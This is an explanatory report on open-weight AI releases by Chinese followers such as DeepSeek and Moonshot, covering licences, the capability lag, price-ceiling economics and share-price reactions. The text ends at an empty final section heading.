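# Open-weight release as a way for followers to commoditize frontier AI models

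## What an open-weight release is, and who leads and who follows

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, so that anyone can download them and run or alter the model. Meta popularized the practice with its Llama models in 2023. Since 2025 the most capable open-weight models have mostly come from Chinese firms, especially DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi). The leaders in AI are chiefly the American firms Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep the weights of their strongest models private. The Chinese firms are followers, whose best models arrive some months after comparable ones from the leaders. A follower that gives away a model nearly as good as a leader's may commoditize the leader's product, meaning that customers can replace it so easily that its price falls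 towards the cost of supplying it.

### How a closed model earns money

Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host. They can talk to GPT or Claude in an app but never get a copy of the model, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Subscribers pay a regular fee for the app. Businesses and programmers use the API, which lets their own software send requests to the hosted model, and pay by the token, a unit of about three-quarters of an English word.

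Developers charge separately for the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model writes. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A programming job that reads a million tokens of code and writes 100,000 would cost about $3 on Kimi and $6 on Opus. The developer uses this revenue to cover hosting, which is mainly the rent of AI chips, and whatever remains has to pay for training. Rivals can offer other models, but nobody else can sell the developer's model at a lower price.

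### What changes when the weights are public

Publishing the weights ends that exclusivity. Any company with enough chips can load the files, sell access to the same model through its own API and set its own price, as far as the licence allows. The developer can still sell access, but it now competes with hosts that offer an identical product.

A developer short of chips may welcome other companies running its model. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and three days later stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights would let Moonshot draw on computing capacity that other companies had already built, while still selling its own subscriptions and API access.

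Only people with the necessary hardware can run an open-weight model. The K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes, and running them requires a large bank of AI chips. Many developers also publish smaller versions, some small enough to run on a phone. To reduce the cost of hosting the large models, they use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model. Kimi K2, from 2025, has a trillion parameters (another word for weights) but uses 32 billion of them for any one token.

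Anyone who holds the weights can also train them further on new material to make a derivative model. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship model. In distillation, a developer instead has a strong model answer many prompts and then trains another model on the answers. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models this way to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of its R1 model at a lower running cost. Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so followers can also use it to learn from leaders' closed models through an API. Open weights make it easier because the developer can generate as many answers as its own chips allow.

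A release is also permanent. The developer can delete its download page, but not the copies on other people's machines. When DeepSeek phased out its V4-Pro model, it sent all API requests for V4-Pro to a newer model, V4.1-Flash, from 14 September 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). API customers had to accept the change, but anyone who had downloaded V4's weights could keep running the old model. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can add a filter or close an account only on its own servers.

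### Open weights, open source and licences

Chinese officials and companies usually call these models "open source", though People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights. Open-source software, by contrast, comes with everything needed to study and rebuild it. For a model, that would include the training code and at least a full account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. There are exceptions, including a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and code.

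The difference hardly matters for price competition, because a host needs only the weights to sell access. It matters more for trust, because outsiders cannot check what went into the training, and for the next generation of models, because a competitor that downloads Kimi K3 does not learn how to make its successor.

A model's licence sets who may use the weights and on what terms. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba and DeepSeek loosened their licences between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Alibaba restricted some sizes of Qwen2.5 to research, and DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, both standard software licences that allow almost any use. Apache 2.0 also protects users against patent claims.

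Moonshot, by contrast, has since tightened its licence terms. Its licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, added to the MIT text a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name. The K3 licence, a year later, keeps that requirement for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, and adds a second. A company that sells model access as a service, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. Almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed that threshold, as the newsletter Interconnected noted. Internal use is exempt, so a bank can run K3 for its own staff free of charge.

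That clause weakens the commoditizing effect where it should be strongest. If every large host owes Moonshot a fee, competition among hosts can push the price down only to hosting cost plus the fee. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 saw the same shift at Zhipu and MiniMax, and its article *免费的代价* ("The price of free") described open licences as becoming a tool for charging. DeepSeek has kept to permissive licences, releasing both V4.1-Flash in September 2026 and its October update under the MIT License.

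### From Llama to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The first Llama models were well behind the frontier. On an average of four tests compiled by SemiAnalysis, Llama 2 scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Many Chinese developers still began by building on Llama. No open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. That December, DeepSeek's V3 came within 1.5 points of GPT-4o's score of 95.5.

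On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. It brought Chinese open-weight models to the attention of people outside the field. In the view of Meinhardt and colleagues, users chose it because it was free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, rather than because it was the best model available. Alibaba followed with Qwen3 on 29 April, Moonshot with Kimi K2 on 11 July, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) with GLM-4.5 on 28 July. Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June, although its chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models. By early December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

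In 2026 the releases became more frequent and much larger. MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.5 appeared three days apart in February (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). On 27 July Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*China Focus*, 2026). Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 the same month and promised to publish the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. In August it released a version with 27 billion parameters.

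Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of additional training. Moonshot began selling it through its own Kimi apps and API on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. It had also sold K3 exclusively for a week or two before releasing the weights.

Leaders and followers do not divide neatly by country. OpenAI and Google publish open-weight model families but withhold the weights of their most capable models, and Amazon released the strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026.

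### How far behind the followers are

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, using an Artificial Analysis index that places models from different years on one scale. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

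| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. Ergo, at 323, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the method gives no estimate of how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score.

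Some of the lag is a business decision. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro twelve days before it made the model available to download, so its own distance from the frontier was closer to 52 days than 64. The true distance could be longer because, as Raschka points out, the leaders may have had private models at the same level well before they sold one. His figures also don't show the gap closing steadily, since Llama 3.1 was almost as close to the frontier in 2024 as K3.1 Pro was in 2026.

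Other measures give a similar or slightly longer lag. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla gets 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, which would mean that closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones. Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, gives a range of two to five months in its autumn report, as summarized in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

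The estimated lag depends more on the choice of test than on the choice of index. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the nine with public questions, but eight to ten months on the eight with private ones. Developers can train towards questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work. The same analysis found that the gap was narrowest around the release of R1, but R1 had one of the longer lags in Raschka's series. Three to five months is a reasonable estimate of the lag on well-known tests at the end of 2026, but it is likely to be too short for new kinds of work.

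### Three questions

A free model that arrives three to five months late does not necessarily reduce the leaders' revenue or lead to lasting adoption. Leaders can still charge for whatever the followers have not yet matched, and downloading a model costs users little and doesn't commit them to keep using it.

It is unclear whether the Chinese state gains from open-weight releases. Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in AI at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, but a government's praise for a policy doesn't show that it designed the policy or benefits from it. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

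If a leader's model can do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems, its developer can restrict access or delay the launch. Once a follower publishes weights with the same ability, neither the follower nor any government can take them back, so the leader's caution delays wide access only by the months the follower needs to catch up and publish. That lag may be different for breaking into computer systems than for general capability.

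## Economic theory: how a free model limits what the leader can charge

### Commoditizing a complement

Two products are substitutes if people buy one when the other gets too expensive, and complements if people tend to buy them together, like cars and petrol. When a product becomes cheaper, demand for its complements rises. In the blog essay *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), former Microsoft product manager Joel Spolsky concluded that a company should try to commoditize its complements, so that whatever its customers buy alongside its product is as cheap as possible.

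One of Spolsky's examples is the personal computer. When Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM, it kept the right to license it to other manufacturers. Hundreds of companies began making near-identical PCs, and competition among them removed most of the profit, while every extra PC increased demand for Microsoft's software. Spolsky used the same reasoning to explain why large companies paid programmers to write free software. IBM, for instance, was turning into a consulting firm, and customers who spend less on software can spend more on consultants.

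Gwern Branwen's *Laws of Tech*, a survey of later cases, describes the pattern in terms of a product's layers. A smartphone needs a radio, an operating system and apps, and it is worth little if any one is missing. Customers will pay only so much for the whole phone, and the companies in each layer compete for shares of that amount. If competition pushes prices in the other layers down to cost, whoever controls the remaining layer can take most of the profit.

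In AI, the layers are roughly chips, data centres, models and the products built on models. A company that sells cloud computing or advertising gains when models get cheaper. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) contrasts Meta, which uses advanced models as a tool for its social networks, with OpenAI, whose business is having the best model. Google had earlier given away TensorFlow, its software for building AI models, which worked especially well with the AI chips in Google's cloud.

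A follower's open-weight model is a substitute for the leader's model and a complement to whatever else the follower sells. The effect on the leader comes from the substitution, and the maximum effect can be calculated.

### The price ceiling

Suppose a customer uses a leader's closed model for some job, and an open-weight model that can also do the job becomes available. Whether the customer stays depends on four amounts, all in dollars per job:

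- *p*, the leader's price;
- *h*, the hosting cost of the open-weight model, including a normal return on the chips;
- *q*, the leader's extra quality, meaning how much more its result is worth to the customer;
- *s*, the switching cost, spread over all the jobs the customer expects to run.

Hosts that all sell the same open-weight model undercut one another until its price is close to *h*. Taboga (2026) makes this point about R1 in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. *h* includes any licence fee, such as Moonshot's for K3.

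Now compare the customer's two options. Call the value of the job *v* if the open-weight model does it, and *v* + *q* if the leader's model does. Staying with the leader leaves the customer with *v* + *q* − *p*. Moving leaves *v* − *h* − *s*. The customer stays if

*v* + *q* − *p* ≥ *v* − *h* − *s*,

which simplifies to

*p* ≤ *h* + *q* + *s*.

The value of the job, *v*, cancels out. A leader without close rivals could charge customers almost as much as the job is worth to them. After the release, its price depends on what it costs to run someone else's model. If the leader's own hosting cost is also about *h*, its margin cannot exceed *q* + *s*.

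The price ceiling set by a free model matters only if it is lower than what the leader already charges. Competition from another closed model may already have pushed the leader's price down before any open release. A leader will not run a model for long at less than its own hosting cost, so if the ceiling falls below that cost, the leader loses the customer.

### An easy job and a hard one

The invented numbers below show how the same release can affect two jobs very differently. Extra quality is the difference in success rates multiplied by the value of a success.

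| | Sorting 1,000 emails | Repairing a large program |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a successful result | $10 | $500 |
| Leader's success rate | 99% | 80% |
| Open-weight model's success rate | 98% | 60% |
| Extra quality (*q*) | $0.10 | $100 |
| Hosting cost (*h*) | $0.50 | $5 |
| Switching cost (*s*) | $0.20 | $10 |
| **Price ceiling** | **$0.80** | **$115** |
| Leader's price before the release | $3 | $20 |

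The leader has to cut its price for the emails by almost three-quarters or lose the work, but it can keep charging $20 for the repair because the customer would pay up to $115.

Better open-weight models would also lower the ceiling on what the leader can charge for the repair job. If a later open-weight model succeeds 79% of the time, the leader's extra quality is worth only $5 and the ceiling falls to exactly $20. Any further improvement forces a price cut, unless the leader has improved its own model in the meantime. With followers three to five months behind, a leader that stopped improving its model would soon have only switching costs to protect its margin.

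The cost of switching, per job, falls as volume rises. If moving the email work to another model takes $2,000 of testing, a customer with 10,000 such jobs pays $0.20 per job, as in the table, but one with 200,000 jobs pays $0.01. The customers with the most easy work should therefore leave first. Taboga gives the example of the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

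### What follows for prices and market shares

Prices should fall most for mid-range closed models, which have a margin to lose and a free alternative that is nearly as good. The cheapest models already sell for little more than their hosting cost, and the best models are much better than the free ones.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) fitted trends to 62 prices from 2020 to 2026. Prices of economy models halved every 1.10 years and those of mid-range models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices followed no steady trend. The flagship result is consistent with a free model limiting what the leader can charge. But prices fell fastest for the cheapest models, probably because those prices follow hosting costs, which were falling quickly for everyone. The evidence is also rough, because the trend lines account for less than a third of the variation in prices and Du sorted the models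 into tiers partly by price. A top model that became cheap could therefore drop out of the flagship group, which would make flagship prices look steadier than they were.

Leaders should also keep the hard tasks. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many different models, and found that closed models handled the high-value tasks while open ones took cheaper work in large volumes. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Expensive models are usually better, so this comparison mixes the effects of price and quality and does not show that customers ignore price. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) followed one marketplace over time and found that the split between open and closed models moved with their relative prices and capabilities, as expected if they compete for the same customers.

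The formula oversimplifies by treating quality as a single number. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found signs that models differ in kind as well as in level, so that a provider without the most capable model can still charge more than cost. One customer may prefer a terse, technical model and another a chatty one, so *q* varies by customer and is negative for some.

The leader cannot see each customer's *q*, and it charges everyone the same price per token. After an open release, it can cut the price for everyone, including customers who would have paid the old one, or keep the price and lose the easy work. Selling several models at different prices, as Anthropic does with Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, eases this tradeoff. But a leader can lose a lot of business to an open release without any change in its list prices.

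The extra quality also includes everything the leader sells around the model. Taboga lists search over current information, reliable computing capacity, contractual guarantees, and the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Publishing the weights supplies none of these. A hospital, for example, may need a supplier it can hold liable for a data breach, and downloading the weights does not give it one. But a large cloud company can host an open-weight model and sign the same kind of contract, so contractual guarantees are not exclusive to the leaders.

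How much a lower price ceiling would hurt the leaders depends on how much revenue they need. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated the annual revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic would need after ten years to justify their spring 2026 valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. If investors require a 15% return and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash, OpenAI needs $1.32 trillion a year and Anthropic $1.47 trillion. If they keep 40%, the requirements fall to $797 billion and $879 billion.

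A price ceiling lowers the percentage of revenue that a company keeps. Ignoring tax, if a company keeps 40 cents of every dollar and cuts its price by a fifth while its costs stay the same, it keeps 20 cents out of 80, or 25%. On Peterson's figures, that would raise OpenAI's required revenue by about two-thirds, and OpenAI would have to sell roughly twice as many tokens at the lower price. About three-quarters of the value in these calculations comes from cash earned after the tenth year, so a lead of a few months is enough only if the company can keep renewing it for a very long time.

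Leaders can also look for profits in other layers. Peterson describes plans for AI companies to earn royalties on drugs or returns on businesses that use their models, and OpenAI already owns a stake in Thrive Holdings. Such income would grow as models got cheaper to run, whoever made them.

### The follower's calculation

A follower that has trained a good model can sell access to it or publish the weights. Publishing makes sense if the gains on its complements, plus any value it places on the leader's losses, exceed the revenue it gives up.

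The follower may give up very little by releasing its model openly. To win the leader's customers with a closed model, it has to charge less than *p* − *q* − *s*. In the email example that is $2.70, which looks attractive while the leader charges $3. But the leader can cut its price towards its hosting cost of $0.50. At $0.50, the follower would have to charge less than $0.20 for a model that costs it $0.50 to run. If another follower has already published an equally good model, the follower has even less to lose.

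The follower could instead keep its model closed and sell access cheaply, which would also lower the most the leader could charge. But it could serve only as many customers as its own chips allowed, and those customers would have to trust it not to raise the price later. Publishing the weights removes both limits, because other hosts can supply the model and nobody can withdraw it.

A company deciding whether to publish a model has already paid to train it, so the training cost should not affect that decision. But the company can keep training new models only if its gains on complements and income from hosting cover the training bills over several generations, or if somebody else pays them.

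In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) compared major model releases and found that companies behave roughly as this reasoning suggests. A 10-point lead over the best existing open model, on a 100-point test, was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to release models openly than other for-profit developers. These findings are correlations and predate the Chinese releases of 2025, so they cannot show why DeepSeek or Moonshot releases its models openly.

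Habibi also has a theoretical model in which outsiders improve a technology after a company publishes it. A small company has few products that would benefit from these improvements, so it prefers to sell access. A company that owns most of the products using the technology has enough engineers of its own and gains little from outsiders. Companies in between are the most likely to publish. In AI, even the largest companies own only a modest share of the possible applications, which puts them in this middle range.

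This analysis assumes that the follower wants profit. A company gains from a rival's loss only if it wins some of the lost business or the rival becomes a weaker competitor. A government may value the loss for its own sake. Suppose publishing a model would cost a company $50 million in API revenue, bring it $30 million in extra cloud sales, and cost the leaders $400 million. The company would lose $20 million overall, so it would keep the model closed. A government willing to spend ten cents to take a dollar from the leaders would value their loss at $40 million, which exceeds the company's $20 million loss, so it would want the model published.

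A state can also count gains that no single company could collect, such as cheaper software for every factory in the country, and China's strength in hardware and robots may make those gains large. But the state's preferences affect a company's decisions only if the state owns, pays or pressures it. Foster lists sovereignty and geopolitics among the possible reasons for the most open releases, citing Falcon, a model from a publicly supported institute in the United Arab Emirates. It is hard to infer the motive from a release alone, because a company with valuable complements would make the same choice as one acting for its government. Better evidence of a state motive would be a company that loses money on release after release while the state covers the losses.

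### A model of customers who learn

The derivation above treated the switching cost as fixed. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let it grow with use and ask how open a developer should be when a rival is about to arrive.

Their model has two periods. In the first, an established developer chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness. A "deployer", a company that builds a product on someone else's model, then decides how much effort to put into adapting the developer's model. In the second period, a newcomer offers an equally capable model at the low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two models.

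Openness is a single number, written η, that covers access to weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. It makes the established developer's model easier to adapt, so the deployer does more with it. It also makes the newcomer's model easier to adapt later, because the deployer can reuse published tools and settings. Working in the other direction, the deployer learns the quirks of the model it already uses, and this knowledge is useless with the rival's. The deployer stays if

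*k* × *Q* ≥ η,

where *Q* is how much it used the model in the first period and *k* is how much it learned from each unit of use. In other words, the experience that ties it to the old model has to outweigh the shared resources that help the new one.

The developer then has three strategies worth considering. It can "harvest" by charging a high fee and being fully open, accepting that the deployer will leave. It can "defend" by keeping the high fee but restricting openness enough to make the deployer stay. Or it can "dominate" by charging a low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns a lot, which lets the developer safely be more open. The table gives the most profitable choice for three values of *k*, with the other numbers taken from one of the paper's illustrations.

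| Learning (*k*) | Best strategy | First fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Deployer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Newcomer |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Established developer |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Established developer |

Stronger learning first makes the developer much less open and then more open again. As a result, a law requiring full openness can backfire. Under such a law, a developer that would have chosen the low fee can no longer keep the deployer, so it raises its fee while it can, and the deployer may adapt the model less than before. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience also helps it use the rival's model.

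The economic model suggests that a leader facing a free rival should cut prices early, before customers have a good alternative, to build up switching costs. It is less useful for predicting how an open-weight release affects prices. In it, the leader has no quality advantage and the newcomer's fee is fixed. More importantly, a developer can be fully open and still charge a high fee. That is possible if it is the only company selling access, but once the weights are public, other hosts can undercut it.

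### A model of strong and weak developers

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) describe a "generalist" that has a base model of a given strength and chooses the model's openness, ω, from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public). A "specialist" then pays to improve the model for a particular use. Revenue equals the improved model's performance, and the two bargain over how to divide that revenue. The more open the model, the less the generalist can charge and the more it has to rely on benefits to its reputation. Openness also lowers the generalist's hosting costs and makes the model cheaper for the specialist to improve.

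The specialist's best choice is to improve performance by

ω × (1 − δ(1 − ω) − *c*ω) / 2,

where δ is the generalist's bargained share of revenue and *c* is the cost of running the model. The strength of the base model does not appear in this expression. With *c* at 0.1, full openness leads to an improvement of 0.45 whatever the starting point. That nearly doubles the revenue from a base model with a performance of 0.5, but adds only 9% if the performance is 5. The owner of a strong model would give up a large income for a small improvement, so it keeps the model closed. The owner of a weak one has more reason to open it at least partly.

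The same logic limits what regulation can do. If a government fines developers whose models are not open enough, it takes a larger fine to get developers of stronger models to open them further. If the fine is too small, the developer pays it, which leaves the developer worse off and the model no more open. If the fine is very large and the standard is strict, the developer may withdraw the model.

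Qiu and colleagues' theory fits Google's practice of publishing its smaller models and keeping its best ones closed. It does not explain Kimi K3 as easily, because K3 was one of the strongest models when Moonshot published it. The theory leaves out rival developers, so a model in it is strong or weak only in absolute terms. For a follower, the relevant comparison is with what customers can already get elsewhere, which is closer to what Habibi measured.

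### What happened with open-source software

When free software spread in the 1990s, established software companies feared it would wipe out their profits. Thirty years later, free and paid software are both large businesses. Taboga attributes this partly to differences between customers. Some companies had the engineers to inspect and modify free software, or used so many copies that licence fees mattered. Many others wanted a finished product with support.

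The market also grew enormously. Free web-server software made it cheaper to publish online, and the new websites needed databases and cloud computing. Established companies learned to make money from the free layer too. Microsoft, once openly hostile to the free operating system Linux, now supports it on its cloud platform. Amazon built a cloud business around free database software it did not own, and Oracle, which sells databases, bought the developer of the free database MySQL. In each case the value moved from the software licence to hosting, support or some other layer.

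The industry did well, but some companies in it did not. Netscape charged businesses for its web browser until Microsoft, which could afford to because it made its money on Windows, gave one away to everybody. Sun Microsystems supported free software and promoted Java, a programming language designed to run on any machine. Spolsky pointed out that Sun, which sold machines, was helping to make its own product interchangeable. Oracle bought what was left of Sun in 2009.

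An older case is closer to what a follower in AI might try. In the 1980s, DEC worried that its competitor Sun's graphics system for workstations would become the standard, so it funded a free alternative, the X Window System, and persuaded many smaller companies to adopt it. Competition moved back to hardware, where DEC was strong. *Laws of Tech* takes this account from the programmer Eric Raymond, who called the manoeuvre "resetting the competition".

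Linux improves continuously because thousands of programmers, many of them paid by companies that use it, contribute changes to a shared version. Taboga notes that open-weight models, by contrast, are corporate products of expensive training runs. Users can make derivatives of Kimi K3, but somebody still has to pay for the next training run. A free operating system can therefore survive the loss of any one sponsor much more easily than a series of free frontier models can.

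The history of software suggests that free models are unlikely to destroy the AI industry's profits as a whole. That history is less reassuring for a leader that earns most of its money from selling access to models, because its position is more like Netscape's than Microsoft's.

### When the strategy fails

A release does little harm to a leader whose model is much better. In the program-repair example, the ceiling was nearly six times the leader's price, and even free hosting would have lowered it only from $115 to $110. Followers can do more harm only by closing the quality gap.

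High switching costs can protect a leader even when a rival's product is just as good. StarOffice was a free alternative to Microsoft Office, but few people moved to it. Spolsky's explanation was that software is not really a commodity until switching costs are zero. He kept using an inferior browser because he was used to one of its keyboard shortcuts. By contrast, he could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and carry on working.

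AI models can resemble either. A program that sends simple requests through OpenRouter can switch models easily. A company that has connected a coding agent to its software, set its permissions and written tests around the agent's behavior has much more to redo if it switches. Taboga also mentions the conversation histories people build up in chat apps, which do not transfer easily to another provider. An open release should therefore put more pressure on API prices than on subscriptions.

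A follower can also lower prices and gain nothing from it. Stability AI funded the development of the Stable Diffusion image models and published them, and they quickly became popular. But few customers wanted its hosted service or its help customizing the models. According to *Laws of Tech*, the gains went to hobbyists, specialized competitors and companies that rented out chips. Stability AI's chief executive lost his job when the investors' money ran out. Midjourney and OpenAI, which kept their image models closed, built successful businesses.

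One developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) thought that startups were unlikely to publish their models because, while big companies have other services to sell, "for small companies, the model itself is all they have." DeepSeek and Moonshot have published theirs anyway, so they must expect to earn money in some other way, have backers who do not need a quick return, or be taking a serious risk.

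A developer can try to recover some of the lost revenue by changing its licence. Elastic tightened the terms for its search software, Elasticsearch, after Amazon and other cloud companies began offering it themselves. Amazon responded by developing its own version from the free code. Moonshot's K3 licence is aimed at the same problem. It may bring in money for the next model, but it would also let the leaders charge more.

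## Market data: prices, revenues and share prices after Chinese releases

If a free model limits what the leaders can charge, their prices should fall first and their revenue later. Share prices can react within hours, because they depend on what investors expect companies to earn. Taboga, of the Bank of Italy, compared two Chinese releases that coincided with large market falls: DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

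### What R1 and K3 cost to use

DeepSeek priced R1 far below comparable models, at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1-preview cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. General-purpose closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost roughly five to seven times as much as R1.

DeepSeek had also reported spending $5.6 million on computing to train R1's base model, not counting earlier research and trial runs. Stanford's AI Index estimated computing costs of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek's figures were mostly self-reported, and later analyses questioned them.

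Moonshot priced K3 much closer to the leaders, at $3 and $15. K3 was more expensive to use than those prices suggest, because it uses so many tokens. It wrote about 130 million output tokens on the test suite behind the Artificial Analysis index, while the median for other models was about 63 million. The cost of running the whole suite reflects both price and token use.

| Model (July 2026) | Weights | Input price | Output price | Tokens per second | Cost of whole test suite |
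|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | 73 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | 58 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | 69 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | 33 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | 177 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | 52 | $640 |

K3 cost 40 to 50% less per token than GPT-5.6 Sol but only 29% less to complete the tests, and it ran at half the speed. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before K3, and Grok 4.5, a closed American model, each completed the same tests for less than a third of K3's cost.

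### How share prices moved

Taboga measured price changes from the close of trading on the first day of each window to the close on the last. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, but investors took several days to react, so the R1 window runs from Friday 24 to Monday 27 January. The K3 window runs from 15 to 17 July 2026, around Moonshot's announcement on 16 July. Moonshot did not publish the weights until 27 July, so investors in this window were responding to a new product and a promise of free weights.

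| | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
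| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies' shares fell the most. Taboga interprets R1 as news about cost. If a developer could train and run a frontier-class model for a small fraction of the usual cost, the industry might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed, which would explain Nvidia's fall. Amazon and Meta, which buy those chips and earn most of their money from other products, rose slightly, as one would expect if cheaper models help companies that sell complements.

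Moonshot made no such claim about K3's cost. Taboga therefore interprets K3's release as news about supply, because one more company could now sell a near-frontier model at near-frontier prices. The most exposed companies sold similar models and little else. Zhipu had just lost its place as the developer of the best open-weight model. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open-weight models, but they have large businesses in shopping, games or phones, and their shares barely fell or even rose.

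The newsletter China AI Dispatch gives two reasons for Zhipu's fall. Investors had expected its revenue to keep growing quickly, which was harder to believe once its customers could switch to a better free model. Zhipu had also been one of very few Chinese AI developers whose shares foreign funds could buy, and Moonshot was now preparing its own listing. But restrictions on selling by some Zhipu and MiniMax shareholders had expired on 8 and 9 July, so some of the selling might have happened without K3.

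The American results fit Taboga's account less well. Alphabet has a search engine, YouTube and a cloud business to protect it, yet it fell 6.5%. Anthropic, which mostly sells access to its models, fell only 1.8%, less than the Nasdaq 100. The comparison is weak, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed, so Taboga used futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few trades can move the price.

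This does not prove that the releases caused the falls. Taboga reports raw changes in share prices, without subtracting the part explained by each share's usual movement with the market, as a standard event study would. Both windows were in earnings season, when companies publish their results, and in July 2026 investors were also repricing chip stocks and following a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Other news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so Taboga does not treat the figures even as an upper limit on the releases' effect.

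Taboga's choice of events is also a problem, because the study covers only two releases, both in windows where commentators had already noticed large moves. Investors may have ignored most of the other strong Chinese models released in those eighteen months.

Investors can also be wrong. They feared that R1 would reduce demand for chips, but Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

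### What customers buy besides the weights

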